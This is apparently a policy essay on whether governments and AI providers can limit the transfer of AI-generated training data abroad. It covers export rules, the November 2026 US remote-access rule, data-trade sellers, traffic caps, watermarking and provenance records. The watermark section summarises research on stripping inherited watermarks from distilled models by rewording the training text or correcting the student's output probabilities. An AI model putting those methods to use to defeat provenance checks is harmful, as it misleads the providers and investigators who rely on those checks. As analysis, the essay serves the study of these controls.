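AI-generated training data mostly can't be stopped at the border. Once a recipient has saved the text, the file fits on a memory stick, looks like the model's ordinary output and falls outside most export and data law. Governments have a better chance of controlling the chips used to generate the text, or the companies that openly sell training data.

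Often the data never crosses a border. If the provider ships its chips to the recipient's country, the recipient can generate the text and train on it there. Export and data rules matter only if the chips stay abroad or someone sells the text across a border.

### How small the files are

The 800,000 traces in the earlier example based on R1 came to 6.4 billion tokens. At about four characters per token, that is 26 gigabytes of plain text, which takes three and a half minutes to send at 1 gigabit per second. Ordinary compression software might shrink the text to a third of that size.

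The model that wrote the text could compress it much further, because it can predict most of its own tokens. At an average of one bit per token, the file would be 0.8 gigabytes. But unpacking it would require running the model again for every token, and the recipient used the provider's chips to avoid that work.

| What crosses the border | Size | What could give it away |
|---|---|---|
| 64 H100s in eight servers | About a tonne | Serial numbers, customs papers, electricity use |
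| Weights of Llama 3.1 405B | 810 gigabytes | File size, and a known fingerprint if unchanged |
| 800,000 traces of 8,000 tokens | 26 gigabytes | Very little |
| 1,000 traces of 10,000 tokens | 40 megabytes | Almost nothing |

The dataset in the last row is roughly the size of the one used in the s1 experiment, where training on 1,000 traces greatly improved a model's performance in mathematics. Many email services would reject the file as too large, but compression would make it small enough to send.

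AI-generated training data would be harder to stop at the border than chips, and even chips get through. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, enough power for roughly a million H100s. Part of their evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Some of those servers contain no AI chips, but the gap gives investigators a place to start, which they would not have with text because no customs office keeps figures on it.

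### Whom the November 2026 rule covers

The newest US rule controls remote use of chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. The data center can be anywhere outside the United States.

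The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS calculates this for each chip by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. For an H100 that is about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster explains that data centers networked to work as one are counted together. The rule also applies if a data center takes on such a customer after the chips have arrived.

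A second part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

BIS says one purpose of the rule is to prevent the training of advanced models, but the background section refers to "training or running" them. The license requirement depends on who the customer is and how much computing power it gets, so a Chinese company that rented 1,000 H100s in Malaysia only to answer its users' questions would also need a licensed supplier. BIS exempts one use, commercial recommender systems such as those in online shops, but it doesn't distinguish between training and inference.

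BIS will consider license applications case by case, so it could approve a data center on condition that the customer only runs models. It would then have to enforce an inference-only allocation, with all the difficulties described so far.

### What the rule does to generated text

The rule limits training data indirectly and loosely, by limiting the chips that can generate it. At the speed DeepSeek reported for its servers, 750 H100s could generate the 6.4-billion-token corpus in about 77 minutes. In a year they could generate more than 40 trillion tokens, over twice as many as Alibaba used to pretrain Qwen2.5. Having fewer chips slows data generation, but speed hardly matters for distillation.

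The rule is harder to apply to text generated by a third party. It covers computing power provided "to or for" a company, directly or indirectly. Suppose a firm in Kenya rents 5,000 chips and generates a corpus to a Chinese developer's specifications. BIS could argue that the data center provided computing power for the developer. That argument would be much weaker if the firm had generated the corpus a year earlier and sold copies to any buyer.

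Chinese companies can also still build data centers inside the United States and use them from abroad, according to Nanos and colleagues. The rule may encourage the arrangement that worries critics of inference-only allocations. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the article by Nanos and colleagues, says that Chinese labs may move their training home and run inference overseas. The chips abroad could generate rollouts and synthetic data as well as serve customers, as long as the suppliers stayed below the threshold or got a license.

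### Earlier rules on cloud computing and weights

For years, companies that couldn't legally buy certain chips could still rent access to them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in 2009 that providing computing power over a network is not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also didn't consider software exported if foreign users could run it on an American server but couldn't download it. By that reasoning, a customer abroad who asks an American model a question isn't receiving an export of the model.

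In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, one of a group of rules that restricted model weights for the first time, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). The new category, 4E091, covered models trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations unless their weights were already public. BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the category.

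Even if the control on weights had been in force, it would not have covered most distillation. Distillation doesn't transfer the teacher's weights, and training a 32-billion-parameter student takes far fewer than $10^{26}$ operations.

The May 2025 guidance on renting out chips instead warned about their use for training. A company that rented chips only to generate training data could argue that it wasn't training anything. The new rule removes that argument by counting all computing power alike. This is simpler to enforce than an inference-only condition, but it also restricts the harmless inference that an allocation is meant to provide.

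US policy has both tightened and loosened. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved license applications for certain chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

The preamble to the EU's AI Act of 2024 counts the computing used for synthetic data generation toward a model's training total, along with pretraining and fine-tuning. If the total reaches $10^{25}$ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk and places extra duties on its developer. Generating the R1-sized corpus takes a twenty-thousandth of that amount. The Act also doesn't restrict where anyone can send the generated text.

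### How export law treats text

US export rules cover goods and also "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. An unpublished guide to making an advanced chip can therefore need a license. A million solved mathematics problems don't fit this definition well. They could help someone develop a language model, but now that 4E091 is gone, there is no specific control on language models that would cover them.

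The rules are stricter for companies on the Entity List, a US blacklist that includes Zhipu. Most exporters need a license to send a listed company anything the export rules cover, even if it would otherwise be unrestricted. If a private corpus counted as technology, an American firm would need a license to sell it to Zhipu.

But the export rules generally don't cover published information. Information counts as published once its owner makes it available to the public without restrictions, for instance by posting it on a public website. So an American university that might need a license to email its reasoning traces to Zhipu could instead post them online for anyone, including Zhipu, to download.

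A recipient may not need to generate its own corpus. The OpenThoughts team released the 1.2 million examples it used to train its reasoning model, and other developers have also released large collections. Congress could change how the law treats published information, but copies of these datasets are already all over the world. A ban on publishing more would also face a First Amendment challenge. In cases about the export of encryption software, US appeals courts held around 2000 that computer source code is speech, and ordinary written text has a stronger claim to protection.

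### Data laws protect people and secrets

The US rule on bulk data, which the Justice Department began enforcing in 2025, wouldn't apply to mathematics traces in any quantity. It restricts sales of large amounts of data to China and five other countries, but covers only certain data related to the US government and data about people, such as genomes, health records, finances and locations. The thresholds for personal data depend on the number of people involved, for example 10,000 for health records, and a mathematics trace contains no personal data.

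The rule can apply to a model that has memorized personal data. In one of its examples, a company knowingly sells users in a restricted country access to a chatbot that could reproduce such data. The company breaks the rule even though it never hands over the original records. A hospital's chat logs could raise the same issue if a recipient sold them as training data.

China also regulates data exports. Under provisions it adopted in March 2024, a company needs a government security assessment to export "important data" or personal information about large numbers of people. Important data is data that could endanger national security or the public interest if it leaked, and a company can generally assume it has none unless officials have told it otherwise. Ordinary model outputs would usually fall in neither category. These rules could matter if a Chinese provider ran an allocation for a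 foreign recipient, but they weren't designed to prevent the transfer of a model's skills abroad.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have focused on distillation of closed American models. H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act, would have the government identify foreign companies that improperly extract such models' abilities and would expose those companies to sanctions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in April 2026. Senators Bill Hagerty and Andy Kim have taken up the same problem. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

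Sanctions punish a company after it has obtained the outputs, but they could still deter a large developer that needs foreign customers, banks or suppliers. They would do little to stop a company from generating training data on an inference-only allocation. A recipient that runs an open-weight model isn't extracting anything from a closed one, and many open-weight licenses, including R1's, allow distillation.

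Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would add control over remote access to the export-control statute itself. Nanos and colleagues list it among pending legislation. It would give rules like BIS's a firmer legal basis, but it too deals with access to chips.

### The trade in training data

A developer can buy AI-generated text instead of generating or collecting it. Resellers offer access to commercial models through their own accounts and can keep a copy of every exchange they pass on. They can then sell the same transcripts to any number of developers. Anthropic has alleged that SenseTime bought transcripts this way.

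A reseller that sells transcripts stands between the model company and the buyer. The model company sees requests from programmers and students using Claude for real work, and nothing in their behavior reveals that someone will later sell the transcripts. Limits on each account would reduce what a reseller could collect, but wouldn't help the company tell resellers that keep transcripts from those that delete them.

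A seven-month investigation by two House committees found that American companies also sell training data openly to Chinese developers. The committees published their report in November 2026 under the heading *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on abilities extracted from American models, and American firms are "helping supply the data" that trains Chinese ones. Most of the report concerns American businesses' growing use of Chinese open-weight models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's owner, Anysphere, as the report's main examples.

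The six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to Forbes reporting cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). Some of the money buys reinforcement-learning environments, which are sets of tasks with a way to check the results, but nobody has published a separate figure for those. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) lists Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing as sellers. These companies also work for American AI developers, and some have had contracts with the US government.

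These companies sell the expert work that an inference-only allocation can't supply. At an illustrative $100 an hour, $500 million would pay for 5 million hours of expert work, or about 2,500 people working full time for a year.

This trade would also be much easier to restrict than the movement of generated text, because the sellers are known companies with contracts, invoices and American staff. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, wants them to choose between Chinese customers and US government contracts, King reports. That might persuade some to leave China, which provided only about 2 percent of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), a critical account of the campaign in a Chinese outlet. But China has plenty of its own doctors and engineers, so a ban would probably slow its developers and raise their costs without cutting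 them off from expert data. A ban would do more harm to a small country with few specialists.

### Limiting the volume that leaves

A provider could cap how much data leaves the cluster, which is a sensible way to protect model weights. Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing traffic for this purpose in May 2025, because weights are so large that transferring them stands out from normal traffic.

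Suppose an allocation serves 10 million people a day and writes 2,000 tokens for each. That is 20 billion tokens, or 80 gigabytes, a day. Llama's weights are as large as ten days of this output, so a thief would have to send them out very slowly. The R1-sized corpus is only a third of one day's output. Sending it out over a month would add about 1 percent to the traffic, which is less than the difference between a weekday and a holiday.

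A tighter cap would start blocking legitimate work before it stopped distillation. To stop a recipient from taking out 1,000 traces, the provider would have to limit the recipient's total exports to less than 40 megabytes, which this service generates in about 43 seconds. A per-user cap would work better against one careless researcher, but a government that runs the service can create as many accounts as it likes.

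Volume limits have some value against larger projects. Microsoft generated about 400 billion tokens of synthetic text for Phi-4, and this allocation would take 20 days to generate that much even if it did nothing else. If a provider sized the allocation to the expected number of users, generating pretraining data on that scale would at least be hard to hide.

### Watermarks that survive into the student

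If providers can't stop the text from leaving, they could mark it so that a model trained on it gives itself away. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described a widely used method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before each token, a secret key and the preceding text divide the vocabulary into a "green" part and a "red" part. The software then makes green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens and calculate

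$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $G$ is the number that are green and $\gamma$ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. With half the vocabulary green, about 100 of 200 ordinary tokens would be green. If 130 are, $z$ is 4.2, which would happen by chance about once in 90,000 texts.

Watermarks don't have to make a service noticeably worse. Google tested a related method, SynthID-Text, on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, and users rated the watermarked answers as highly as the unwatermarked ones.

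A student trained on watermarked text picks up some of the teacher's preference for green tokens. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) detected this in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, even when only 5 percent of a model's fine-tuning data was watermarked, with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm. The trace can be faint, so the test may need a lot of text. If 51 percent of a student's tokens were green instead of 50, an inspector would need about 45,000 tokens, from varied contexts, to match the confidence in the 200-token example.

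Ma and colleagues' method for rewriting reasoning traces can also plant a signature that the student model inherits. They detected this signature reliably, with almost no false alarms.

These tests didn't include a developer who was trying hard to remove the watermark. Pan, Liu and colleagues tested such attempts in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025). One method identified the tokens the watermark favored and had a model reword the training text to avoid them. Another left the training text alone and corrected the student's probabilities as it generated text. Both removed the inherited watermark, and the second also preserved most of what the student had learned. Gu, Li and colleagues found in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2024) that further training on ordinary text can also gradually remove a watermark.

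Rewording the text would take a recipient little compute, but the recipient would have to use its own chips because the provider's would add the watermark again. Rewriting 6.4 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about $10^{20}$ operations, or about 290 H100-hours at a tenth of peak speed, compared with about 1,700 H100-hours to train the 32-billion-parameter student.

A recipient that runs an open-weight model with its own software could leave the watermark out, so the provider would have to require the watermark and check for it in the recorded output. To run the test, the provider would also need the student model, or at least its answers. These are easy to get if the recipient releases the student publicly, but not if a ministry keeps it on a private network.

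A positive watermark test doesn't show how the developer got the text, which may have come from chatbot answers that people posted online. The watermark is most useful as supporting evidence when investigators already have another reason to suspect a particular model.

### Provenance records

A provider could also require records of where training data came from. Each dataset would come with a signed statement naming the model that generated it and the permitted uses, and a developer would have to present these statements for all the data it trained on. An honest university could then see that a study guide was off limits before using it.

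Current records of training data are poor. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues checked more than 1,800 text datasets for the Data Provenance Initiative and found that popular hosting sites listed no license for over 70 percent of them. The licenses they did list were wrong more than half the time. Most of these errors and omissions came from people who had no reason to hide anything.

China has required AI companies to label generated content since September 2025, including with hidden labels in a file's metadata that name the company responsible. The rules forbid people to remove the labels maliciously, but copying the text into a new file leaves the metadata behind.

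The provider could keep its own record of all output from the allocation, or fingerprints of that output, and search a suspicious dataset for matches. Fingerprints of short overlapping passages would still match after light editing, but not after thorough rewording, and they would produce false matches on common phrases and standard code. Matches could show that a published dataset came from the allocation, but the provider can't check a dataset that nobody publishes.

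The House committees noted in their report that models are far harder to trace than equipment, because people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products. A corpus is even easier to alter, because anyone with a text editor can do it.

### Who would pay for tighter controls

A strict limit on moving generated text would mostly affect people who aren't trying to build a powerful model. Suppose the law required a license to send more than 10 megabytes of AI-generated text abroad, a limit low enough to cover the thousand traces. Ten megabytes is about 2.5 million tokens, or some 20 novels. A translation agency or a software company with programmers in two countries could exceed that limit in a day. To find violations, customs officers would have to read encrypted traffic or rely on companies to report themselves.

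Researchers publish reasoning traces so that others can check their results, compare training methods and look for dangerous behavior in models. If they had to apply for a license first, many would probably stop publishing them. Large developers could carry on because they can generate their own data, but universities in poorer countries and small laboratories depend much more on datasets that others have paid to produce.

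A condition against training on outputs might also ban things the provider wants the recipient to do. For example, a health service could use a large model on the allocation to write examples in a local language, then use them to train a small model that runs offline on a clinic's laptop. This is distillation, and it is one of the most useful things a country with few chips could do with an allocation. The condition would need an exception for it, perhaps for student models below a maximum size, and the provider would then have to trust the recipient about which models it had trained.
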